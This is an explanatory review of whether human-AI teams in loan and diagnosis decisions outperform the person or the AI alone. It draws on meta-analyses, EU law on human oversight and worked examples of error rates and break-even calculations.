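# Human-AI decision making in finance and medicine: why teams rarely beat the better of their two members

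## Why people are kept in loan and diagnosis decisions, and what the team should achieve

In human-AI decision making, a computer system supplies a recommendation or a risk estimate and a person makes the final choice, which is called an AI-assisted decision. Lenders use it to decide who gets credit, and hospitals use it to read scans and reach diagnoses. The person and the AI form a team, which is judged by its final decisions. People and computer models tend to make different mistakes, so in principle each could correct some of the other's. But in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the experiments and found that the team usually does better than the person but worse than the AI alone.

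### One loan and one scan

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, reconstructed how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, including bank staff, debt counsellors and supervisors. One adviser told them about a couple in which the man had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance pay would easily cover those months.

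An application like this one starts with a form. The bank's system rates the applicant on the bank's own data, such as income, expenses and account history, and adds an outside credit agency's score, which reflects missed payments, credit cards and current loans. Rules set by the bank's management turn the result into a traffic-light rating. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. If the rating is yellow, the loan officer passes the application to a risk analyst, who weighs further criteria and decides largely independently of the system. The form has no field for the couple's circumstances, so the system records a man without income and recommends against the loan. An adviser who has heard the whole story can overrule it, and staff sometimes take an application out of the automated process and handle it by hand. According to the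 interviewees, these German systems apply fixed rules and do not learn from data, although front-desk staff often call them AI. The sequence of data, recommendation and human decision is the same at a bank that uses a machine-learning model, which derives its own rules from past loans.

Chest X-rays can be handled in a similar way. Suppose a patient with a cough comes to a hospital whose model has learned from many earlier X-rays with known diagnoses. The model computes a 30% probability of pneumonia from the new image. The hospital's software flags every image above 20%, so the radiologist sees this one flagged. She also has the patient's records, which include an X-ray from two years ago with the same shadow in the same place, and she reports no pneumonia. Her report is an override, a final decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Whether it was a good one depends on whether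 the patient turns out to have pneumonia.

### Estimates, thresholds and errors

The 30% in this example is a risk estimate, the probability of the outcome the decision maker worries about, which is pneumonia here and default in lending. A threshold turns the estimate into a recommendation, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a loan earns the bank €1,000 if the customer repays and costs it €9,000 if the customer defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*) × 1,000 is more than *p* × 9,000, which means when *p* is below 10%. In general, the break-even probability is *g* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain from a good loan and *l* is the loss from a bad one. A hospital can reason in the same way, but it first has to decide how many needless treatments are as bad as one missed pneumonia, and doctors may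 well disagree about that.

Any imperfect decision threshold leaves two kinds of error. A bank grants loans that go bad or refuses loans that customers would have repaid, and a hospital misses diseases or raises false alarms. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can mislead when used alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, and a model flags 85 of those and 90 of the 900 from healthy patients. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, is 85%, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it doesn't flag, is 90%. Its accuracy is 89.5%, slightly lower than the 90% of a useless model that never flags anyone. More than half of its 175 flags are false alarms, so a radiologist using this model has good reason to overrule its flags often, provided that she overrules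 the right ones.

Two further measures assess the estimates themselves. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the estimates match actual frequencies. If they are well calibrated, about 70% of the cases with an estimate of 70% turn out positive. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a programming error halved every estimate, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but calibration would change. The bank in the example would then lend at a stated risk of 8%, expecting to earn €200 per loan, but would lose €600 per loan because the true risk was 16%.

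The remaining terms describe what the person does with the AI's output. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting the AI when it is right. Automation neglect, a milder form, is giving its estimate too little weight. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call reliance appropriate when a person who was wrong at first accepts correct advice, or a person who was right at first ignores incorrect advice. All of these judgments are made in hindsight, because a radiologist reading a scan does not know whether she or the AI is mistaken.

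### What a person is there for

The most common argument for keeping a person in these decisions is that they have information the model lacks, because a model works only from digitised data. Hemmer and colleagues point out that a radiologist can also talk to the patient and read the records. A loan officer learns things in conversation that no form records. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) add in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* that the person's goal may differ from the one the model is trained for. A banker may care about a long relationship with a client as well as the risk of default. Developers also often have to train a model on a stand-in for what matters. Rastogi and colleagues cite a hospital tool that used the cost of a patient's past care to measure need, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. A person who thinks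 about need directly has a chance of noticing when cost is a poor measure of it.

Models also detect small numerical variations that people overlook, and they learn from far more cases than any doctor or banker sees in a career. People are quick to see causes, sometimes where there are none. An adviser told Züger and colleagues that a sound loan application can fail because someone in the credit department remembers a default in the same industry. People therefore contribute both real information and prejudice, and only outcomes can show which prevails.

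People are also kept in loan decisions to handle unusual cases, such as the couple with the severance pay or parents on parental leave. One bank employee recalled a home loan for a family on parental leave that went through only because a colleague proposed doing everything manually. Züger and colleagues call this the special case handling role. Staff in this role can recognise a case that the system cannot represent and have the authority to treat it differently. Online applications without a free-text field weaken this safeguard because the unusual fact may never reach anyone. The interviews are good evidence of how banks work and what their staff value, but they include no comparison of repayment, so they cannot show whether the manual decisions were better.

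People are also kept in these decisions for accountability. When a loan refusal or a missed tumour leads to a complaint, the applicant or patient wants someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. Züger and colleagues warn that an organisation can abuse this by putting a person into the process mainly to absorb the blame, without the time, information or authority to change anything. A loan officer in that position is liable for decisions that the software has in effect already made.

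### What European law requires

European Union law often requires a person to be involved in loan and diagnosis decisions, however accurate the software is. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts purely automated decisions about individuals, whether or not the software learns from data. According to Züger and colleagues, the European Court of Justice held in the Schufa case, named after the German credit agency, that a process still counts as solely automated if the human decision "draws strongly" on the system's output. A lending process therefore still counts as solely automated if the loan officer merely accepts the system's recommendations.

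The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias named in the Act, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of singling it out.

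The clause has clear limits as a guide to building a good team. A loan officer who is aware of a bias may still click "accept" when they have only five minutes per file. The company that builds the system can improve the interface and the instructions, but the bank or hospital controls the workload. The article also does not mention under-reliance, although a doctor who rejects a correct warning can harm a patient just as much as one who accepts a false reassurance.

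Credit scoring is high-risk under the Act because, according to *Recital 58*, a score determines a person's access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and it can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination or create new ones. Fraud detection is exempt. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also exclude systems that assess only companies, from their balance sheets and financial statements, and systems that assess the owner who backs a company's loan, since the company is the main beneficiary. The guidelines count scores for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, even if a credit agency produces the score and a different firm makes the decision, but they exclude software that only values the collateral. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring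 a human in the process, since human oversight is a duty for systems in that class.

Diagnostic AI falls into the same class under a separate rule. That rule covers AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an assessment by an outside body. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this applies to the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including imaging and decision-support software.

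None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists by name, including the triage of emergency patients. They apply from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

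For hospitals, even the later date is provisional. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR applies regardless, so the postponement does not permit a bank to let software refuse consumer loans on its own.

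### Helping the person, or beating both

People who set up such a team often say that they want it to be "better", and this can mean two things. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Complementary team performance means that it does better than the person alone and better than the AI alone on the same cases. If *L* stands for the error rate, augmentation requires

*L*(team) < *L*(person),

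and complementary team performance, in the definition that Ferrario and colleagues give, requires

*L*(team) < min { *L*(person), *L*(AI) }.

Suppose that a doctor alone errs in 20 of 100 cases, the AI alone errs in 10, and the doctor with the AI's help errs in 14. The hospital has achieved augmentation, and its patients are better off than before. It has not achieved complementary team performance, since the AI alone would have made four fewer errors. The two aims differ only when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, because otherwise the team has to beat the doctor's own error rate to meet either one. Readers can't tell whether the AI is more accurate from a report that compares the team only with the unaided doctor.

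The weaker aim is enough when the AI cannot be used alone. If a bank may not let software decide on consumer loans, its alternative to the team is the loan officer without the software, and going from 20 errors to 14 is an improvement. The AI's own error count is still useful because it shows how much good advice the officers reject. But accuracy and the law conflict here. With an AI that errs half as often as the officer, the officer could reach 10 errors by accepting every recommendation, though under the Schufa judgment this does not count as a human decision. Officers can satisfy both demands only if they depart from the AI in the right cases, which is much harder than departing from it occasionally.

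Augmentation is not enough when the law would allow automation and the organisation keeps a person to improve accuracy. A bank that scores companies may be in this position. If its officers and its model together make 14 errors in a hundred decisions where the model alone makes 10, the bank is paying its officers and getting worse decisions. It may still want them to answer to customers or handle the odd case, but then it should give that as the reason and recognise that their involvement adds four errors per hundred decisions.

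A team can outperform both of its members and still perform badly. If a doctor errs in 45 of 100 cases and an AI errs in 44, a team that errs in 43 achieves complementary team performance, but its error rate is still too high for patients to rely on it. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an average can also hide a group of patients or applicants for whom the team does worse, and that the definition ignores the resources the improvement requires. Avoiding one error per hundred scans may justify a few extra seconds of a radiologist's attention on each scan. If it takes ten extra minutes on each, the hospital needs more than sixteen hours of a specialist's time for every error it avoids.

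## Comparing the team with the person alone and the AI alone

The hospital team makes 14 errors per hundred cases, fewer than the doctor alone (20) but more than the AI alone (10). Whether the team seems to do well therefore depends on the baseline, the result that researchers compare it with. Many studies of AI-assisted decisions used only the unaided person as the baseline and concluded that the AI helped.

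### Earlier studies that reported success

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reexamined a group of studies in which an AI recommended an answer and explained it. The original researchers had all reported that people did better with this help. Bansal and colleagues compared the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the team, and found that the AI alone beat the team in every study. The last column below gives the share of the gap between the person's score and the AI's that the team closed.

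| Task | Measure | Person alone | Team | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | Normalised Brier score | 0 | 0.682 | 1 | 68% |
| Risk of hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) | AUC | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 80% |
| Income category | Accuracy | 65% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Fake hotel reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% | 65% |
| Nutrition | Accuracy | 46% | 74% | 75% | 97% |
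| House prices | Average error | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 | 76% |

A Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what actually happened. In the loan row, the scale runs from 0 for the unaided person to 1 for the AI, so 0.682 means that the team closed about two thirds of the gap between them. This figure doesn't show whether the gap was large or small in money. The hypoxemia row is easier to interpret. The AUC was 0.66 for doctors alone, 0.78 for doctors using the software, and 0.81 for the software alone. A hospital that saw only the first two figures would conclude that doctors should use the software. If it also saw the third, it would have to ask why the doctors are involved, since their involvement lowers the AUC by 0.03.

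Where a paper reported several experiments, Bansal and colleagues used the one in which the person and the AI were closest in skill, which should have given the team its best chance. They suggest two reasons why no team beat both its members. The AIs were so much more accurate than the people that people could catch few of the AIs' errors, and the set-up may have encouraged a simple habit, such as always or never trusting the AI. When they ran their own experiments with an AI about as accurate as the participants, the teams did beat both members.

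### The same experiments against four baselines

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, made this comparison on a much larger scale with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, many of which tested several conditions, giving 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

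The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error in dollars or the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the team − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive value means that the team did better than the baseline.

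On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than the person alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and 0.23 lower than the better of the two members (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). If scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the team is 6.4 points more accurate than the person and 2.3 points less accurate than the better member. The experiments therefore show augmentation on average but not complementary team performance.

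Vaccaro and colleagues also made two other comparisons from the same data. The teams scored +1.14 against the worse member and +0.30 against the AI alone, although the interval for the second figure just includes zero. Teams can be ahead of people on average, and possibly ahead of AIs on average, and still be behind the better member, because the better member is sometimes the person and sometimes the AI. Suppose that in one experiment the person scores 60%, the AI 80% and the team 75%, and in another the person scores 90%, the AI 60% and the team 92%. The averages are then 75% for people, 70% for AIs and 83.5% for teams, but the better member averages 85%. The team therefore has to be compared with the better member within each experiment, on the same cases.

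The "person alone" in these figures is the average participant. A team can beat both the average doctor and the AI and still do worse than the best specialist in the hospital. A hospital that could send difficult scans to that specialist has reason to compare the team with the specialist too.

### Who is better alone

How teams compared with their members depended most on which member was more accurate alone. Teams beat both members by an average of 0.46 where people were better alone, but fell short of the AI by an average of 0.54 where the AI was better. Even so, AI help improved people's results more when the AI was better than they were (by 0.74) than when it was worse (by 0.40). A bank that buys a more accurate model can therefore expect its loan officers to improve more but still fall short of the model.

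This pattern explains much of the overall average, because the AI was the better member in 249 of the 370 comparisons. If each member had been better in half of them, the same two averages would have given a result close to zero. The figure of −0.23 therefore depends partly on which AIs researchers happened to pair with which people. As models improve, the AI will be the better member in more banks and hospitals, and in those cases the team tends to do worse than the AI alone.

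Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from the experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Participants spotted fake hotel reviews or named the bird in a photograph. Both tasks used the same kind of screen and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
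| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has misidentified one, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI's recommendation.

The experiments are small and rather artificial. Cabrera and colleagues had about 25 online crowd workers for each condition of each task. The AI was a mock-up with prepared answers. The researchers described it as 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases. It got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 3 of 10 cases from two difficult groups, such as pairs of similar woodpeckers. In the bird task, the team beat both the person alone and the AI alone when the screen warned participants that the AI was weak on the type of case in front of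 them. Without these warnings, participants were not significantly better overall than people working alone, and they were significantly worse on the woodpeckers. People working alone were better than the AI at telling the woodpeckers apart, but that ability was evidently not enough for participants to know when to trust the AI.

A third task, classifying satellite images, fits the pattern less well. People alone were right about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI, but the AI's help made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues point out that people had little room to improve.

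The pattern also has a simpler explanation. In nearly all of the experiments in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision. A person who is better than the AI can match the better member by ignoring all advice, and every good correction they accept is a gain. A person who is worse than the AI has to give up their own judgement most of the time to do the same. If people generally lean towards their own opinion and accept some good advice, they will beat the better member when they are better than the AI and fall short when they are worse, even if they are not especially good at telling good advice from bad.

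### Decisions and created content

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared kinds of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose between options or gave a number, teams did worse than their better member by 0.27. Lending and diagnosis are tasks of this kind. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, teams did better than their better member by 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks is not, since only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved them.

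Among decision tasks, the average varied with the kind of answer required. It was −0.53 for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, −0.81 when participants had to give a number, such as a price or a probability, and +0.11 when they chose among several categories. The kind of data also mattered, with an average of −1.08 for tasks based on numbers alone and +0.07 for tasks based on images. A loan officer's work with a table of income and account data is closer to the numerical tasks, and a radiologist's work is closer to the image tasks.

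These subgroup figures are only suggestive, because Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately. They could not tell whether numerical data cause the loss or whether AIs have a larger lead over people in numerical tasks. The second explanation is plausible, because with numerical data the teams trailed the AI alone by almost as much as they trailed the better member.

### How far the average can be trusted

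The average difference between the team and its better member hardly changed when Vaccaro and colleagues removed outliers, and it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single experiment or paper they left out. They found no sign that journals had favoured particular results for this comparison, but they did find such signs for the comparison with the person alone, so the +0.64 may be too high.

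The average effect predicts little about any particular team. About 98% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The true effects have a variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is nearly five times the size of the average. Among the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks, the team beat both members in 140, or 44%. A given bank's team could therefore do better or worse than its model, and the odds depend heavily on whether the bank's officers or its model are better alone.

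Another concern is that 164 of the 370 comparisons used crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments and have less knowledge and less at stake than a doctor. Their teams did somewhat worse than the others (−0.29 against −0.14), but the difference is not significant. The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, so there is no evidence here that expertise alone solves the problem, although the estimate for experts is imprecise.

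The average result also rose over time, from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect. Vaccaro and colleagues think that researchers may have begun to design studies with complementary performance in mind. But from 2020 to 2022 the benefit to the person barely changed, while the team's result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to +0.82. This suggests that the later experiments paired people with AIs that were weaker relative to them, so the rise may not reflect better teamwork.

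In more than 95% of the human-AI systems tested, a person received the AI's input and then made the final choice. AI-assisted decisions in most banks and hospitals work the same way, so the result applies to them, but it is weak evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval wide enough to include substantial losses.

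Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the paper, one reviewer objected that hospitals and courts keep people in the process because they fear rare, serious errors, which barely affect an average. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this matters and recommended measures that weight errors by how serious they are. Such weighting can change how the doctor, AI and team compare in the example where they make 20, 10 and 14 errors per hundred cases. Suppose the errors divide as follows, and the hospital considers a missed disease as bad as ten false alarms.

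| | Missed diseases | False alarms | All errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 2 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| AI alone | 3 | 7 | 10 | 37 |
| Team | 1 | 13 | 14 | 23 |

The AI alone makes the fewest errors, but the team clearly beats both members when errors are weighted by how serious they are. A hospital should therefore choose its measure before making the comparison, because otherwise it can pick whichever one makes its team look good.

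### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The meta-analysis covers few systems like today's chatbots, which can discuss a case as well as make a recommendation. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Their run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better member by 0.35. The agents may have made mistakes that the researchers missed when they checked samples of 30 papers per stage, but the result is very close to the earlier one.

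The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because fewer than one in eleven comparisons included a score for the AI alone. The shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Researchers evidently still leave out the AI-alone baseline, which Bansal and colleagues noticed was missing in 2021. Companies may do the same. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan, in *When humans and AI work best together*, that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommended randomised tests comparing the person, the AI and the two together.

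*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports a similar result in health care. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that AI usually helped the clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

Teams sometimes beat both of their members even when the AI is more accurate than the person, at least when the two can work on a question together. In the experiments in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone, so they must have done more than copy its answers.

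Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the original meta-analysis is too pessimistic because the participants had little chance to learn. They went through all 74 papers again and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers as they went along, so people in the other experiments could not discover where the AI tended to go wrong. Every comparison came from a laboratory or online setting, so none shows what happens after a year of daily use.

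Among studies in which the AI explained its recommendations, Berger and colleagues found an average effect size of +0.30 when participants learned the correct answers and −0.31 when they didn't. Without explanations, learning the answers made no clear difference. The +0.30 average comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No study assigned this feedback at random, so the tasks with feedback may also have been easier for teams in other ways. It is reasonable to think that feedback helps when the AI explains its recommendations, but testing this requires experiments that vary only the feedback.

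Even if Berger and colleagues are right, banks will find it hard to benefit. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days and can compare it with her own reading and the AI's. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a customer repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

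## Working out how much a team could gain

Before setting up a human-AI team, a hospital can estimate how much the team could gain. It needs past cases with known outcomes, the AI's answer to each, and the answer a doctor gave without seeing the AI's. A bank can do the same only for the loans it granted. Each case then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether only the human, only the AI, both, or neither was right.

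### Four groups of cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI have each given a yes-or-no answer on the same 100 X-rays. The table shows the results for this AI and for a better one that the hospital might buy next year.

| | First AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74 | 77 |
| Only the AI right | 14 | 18 |
| Only the doctor right | 6 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 2 |
| **Score of the AI alone** | 88 | 95 |
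| **Score of the doctor alone** | 80 | 80 |
| **Score of a perfect referee** | 94 | 98 |

The perfect referee is an imaginary person who sides with the right party in every disagreement. Even this referee misses the cases in the fourth group, because the doctor and the AI give the same wrong answer, so there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

With the first AI there are 20 disagreements, and in each of them exactly one party is right. If the doctor never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the team's score is

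team = both right + *a* × (only the AI right) + *b* × (only the doctor right),

where *a* is the share of the AI's correct answers that she accepts when she had disagreed, and *b* is the share of her own correct answers that she keeps when the AI disagrees. Suppose she sides with the right party 70% of the time in both situations. The team then scores 74 + 0.7 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 88, exactly what the AI scores alone.

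### The break-even rate

A doctor who always followed the AI would also settle 14 of the 20 disagreements correctly, since the AI is right in 14 of them. The break-even rate is therefore

(only the AI right) / (all disagreements) = 14/20 = 70%.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a doctor can do better than working alone just by always following a more accurate AI. To add anything to the AI, the doctor has to do better than always following it.

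With the better AI, the break-even rate rises to 18/21, or about 86%. A doctor who still settles 70% of disagreements correctly now brings the team to 77 + 0.7 × 21 = 91.7. Her patients are better off than they were with the first AI, but the team, which tied with that AI, is now 3.3 points behind the better one. As the AI improves, the doctor must judge disagreements more accurately to add anything, and she can add less. Even if she settled every disagreement correctly, the team would score only three points above the better AI, compared with six above the first.

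The same arithmetic helps explain why teams often beat the person but not the AI. To beat her own score of 80 with the first AI, the doctor needs to settle more than 30% of the disagreements correctly. If she settles between 30% and 70% correctly, the team does better than she does alone but not better than the AI, which is augmentation without complementary team performance. With the better AI, this range widens to 14–86%.

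A hospital can also calculate the break-even rate from the AI's lead in accuracy, *G*, and the share of cases on which the two disagree, *D*:

break-even rate = ½ + *G* / (2*D*).

For the first AI, this rate is ½ + 8/40, or 70%. A bigger lead raises the rate, and more frequent disagreement lowers it. If the person is the more accurate member, *G* is the person's lead, and the team has to beat the person instead.

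The team's score equals the AI's score plus the doctor's correct overrides minus her wrong ones, so the team beats the AI only if more than half of her overrides are correct. At 70%, she makes 4.2 correct and 4.2 wrong overrides per hundred X-rays with the first AI, and 2.1 correct and 5.4 wrong with the better one. Her judgement is no worse, but the better AI is wrong so rarely that most of her overrides are mistaken.

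### Complementarity potential

Hemmer and colleagues call the team's room for improvement its complementarity potential, defined as the error that remains when the better member works alone. With the first AI, this is 12 cases per hundred. They divide it into two parts. The inherent potential consists of the cases that only the weaker member gets right, which here are the doctor's six. The collaborative potential consists of the six cases that both get wrong, which the team can solve only if the two arrive together at an answer that neither had alone.

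This second part matters more when there are several possible answers. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer, when the tumour is actually benign. The radiologist may reach the correct diagnosis if she sees which regions of the scan the AI relied on and combines them with the patient's history. If both were wrong in a yes-or-no decision, they would have given the same answer, and she would have to reject it despite their agreement.

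They also distinguish a team's potential gain from the gain it achieves. In their illustration, an AI makes 13 errors in 25 cases, a person makes 15, and both are wrong in five. The potential gain is 13 cases, of which eight are inherent (only the person is right) and five are collaborative (both are wrong). The team makes nine errors, four fewer than the AI alone, so it has realised four of the 13. It gained three cases in which the person rightly overruled the AI and three that neither had solved alone, but it lost two that the AI had right. A hospital that knew only the net gain of four would not see those two losses.

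The inherent potential can also include luck. In the 100 X-rays, the first AI is wrong 12 times and the doctor is right in six of those cases, as many as she would expect to get right by tossing a coin. She may have had good reasons for those six answers, or she may have guessed in all 12 cases. A referee who knows the outcomes can pick out the lucky guesses, but a doctor deciding on a new patient cannot tell them from the unlucky ones.

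This may explain a result in *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023). Online participants judged from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right in 70% of cases and people alone in 72%. The best of three designs, which took account of how likely the person and the AI each were to be right on each case, raised the team to 77%. Ma and colleagues attributed the modest gain partly to overlap, since there were few cases that only one member could handle.

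Ma and colleagues may be right that there was little to exploit, even though exactly one member was right in about 30% of the answers. People alone were right in about 80% of the cases that the AI got right, which implies that in every hundred answers, both were right in 56, only the AI in 14, only the person in 16 and neither in 14. But people were right in only 16 of the 30 cases that the AI got wrong, which is little better than guessing, so much of the apparent potential may have been luck.

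One way to check is to give the same cases to several people. If most of them get a case right that the AI gets wrong, they probably weren't just lucky. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) found such cases among 4,800 distorted photographs of everyday objects and animals. For some pictures, all six participants gave the correct name with high confidence, while at most one of five AI models did. For others the reverse was true, so people and models can have real and different strengths.

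### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer and colleagues trace a team's potential to gain to two differences between its members. The person and the AI may have different information, as when only the loan officer has heard about a severance payment. They may also process the same information differently. Many experiments offered neither advantage. Rastogi and colleagues point out that researchers have often given untrained crowd workers tasks that require expertise, or withheld any information the AI lacked. A team in such an experiment can gain little, however well the researchers design the interface.

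Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of information by asking 101 people to estimate the prices of 15 houses. Everyone saw the address, the size and the number of rooms, which the AI also used, and about half also saw a photograph that the AI did not have. Participants gave an estimate, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final price. The AI alone was wrong by $163,080 on average. Teams without the photograph were wrong by $160,095, which is not a significant improvement, but teams with the photograph did significantly better than the AI, with an average error of $148,009.

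The photograph increased the inherent potential from about $43,000 to $62,000 per house, and the share of it that participants realised from 34% to 45%. Even with the photograph, they lost almost half of what they gained. They improved on the AI by $27,860 per house where their own estimates were better, but lost a net $12,789 through final prices that were worse than the better of the two initial estimates.

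A second experiment tested different abilities. It had 144 participants, who classified 15 distorted pictures with one of two AIs. Hemmer and colleagues trained one AI in the standard way. They trained the other partly on people's answers, so that it would learn to recognise the pictures that people find hard. Both scored 73% on the 15 pictures. The error rates that Hemmer and colleagues report imply these groups, in rounded percentages:

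| | Standard AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 46 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 28 |
| Only the person right | 6 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 2 |
| **Score of the team** | 75 | 85 |

The team gained two points over the standard AI and 12 over the complementary one. Most of the difference came from the number of cases that only one member had right, which rose from 16 to 52 per hundred, and from the break-even rate, which fell from 60% to 53%. Better judgement explains little of it. If participants changed nothing outside those cases, they settled about 72% of them correctly with the standard AI and 76% with the complementary one. With the complementary AI, participants kept more of their own correct answers (89% against 58%) but also rejected more of the AI's correct ones (about 36% against 18%). They seem to have become more self-reliant in general as well as more discerning.

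A hospital could therefore gain more by choosing an AI that makes mistakes on different cases from its doctors than by training the doctors to judge disagreements. But the experiment makes this look easier than it is, because Hemmer and colleagues picked 15 pictures on which the complementary and standard AIs scored the same. On the full set of test pictures, the complementary AI was wrong on 34% and the standard one on 27%. A hospital would have to weigh the complementary AI's more useful disagreements against its lower accuracy when used alone.

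### How correlated errors limit the gain

The four groups are based only on who was right, but people and AIs can also report how sure they are. A statistical model can use their confidence to combine their answers, and Steyvers and colleagues worked out how accurate such a combination can be. Their model takes a person's answer and confidence (low, medium or high) and the AI's probabilities, and learns from past cases how much weight to give each.

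The result depends on two things. One is each member's ability to separate right from wrong answers, *d*, which is the distance between its typical scores for the two, measured against the scatter of those scores. The other is the correlation *ρ* between the members' scores. It is 0 if they err independently and close to 1 if the same cases mislead both. When the scores of both members scatter equally, the ability of the combination is given by

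*d*² = (*d*ₚ² + *d*ₐ² − 2*ρdₚdₐ*) / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *p* stands for the person and *a* for the AI. Subtracting *d*ₐ² gives the improvement over the AI alone:

(*dₚ* − *ρdₐ*)² / (1 − *ρ*²).

This is zero when *ρ* equals *dₚ*/*dₐ*. If a person is less accurate than the AI and their errors are correlated to that degree, the person's judgment adds nothing, even when a model weighs both judgments perfectly.

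With the doctor at 80% and the first AI at 88%, the formula gives these results for yes-or-no answers:

| Correlation | Best combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% |
| 0.4 | 89.3% |
| 0.5 | 88.7% |
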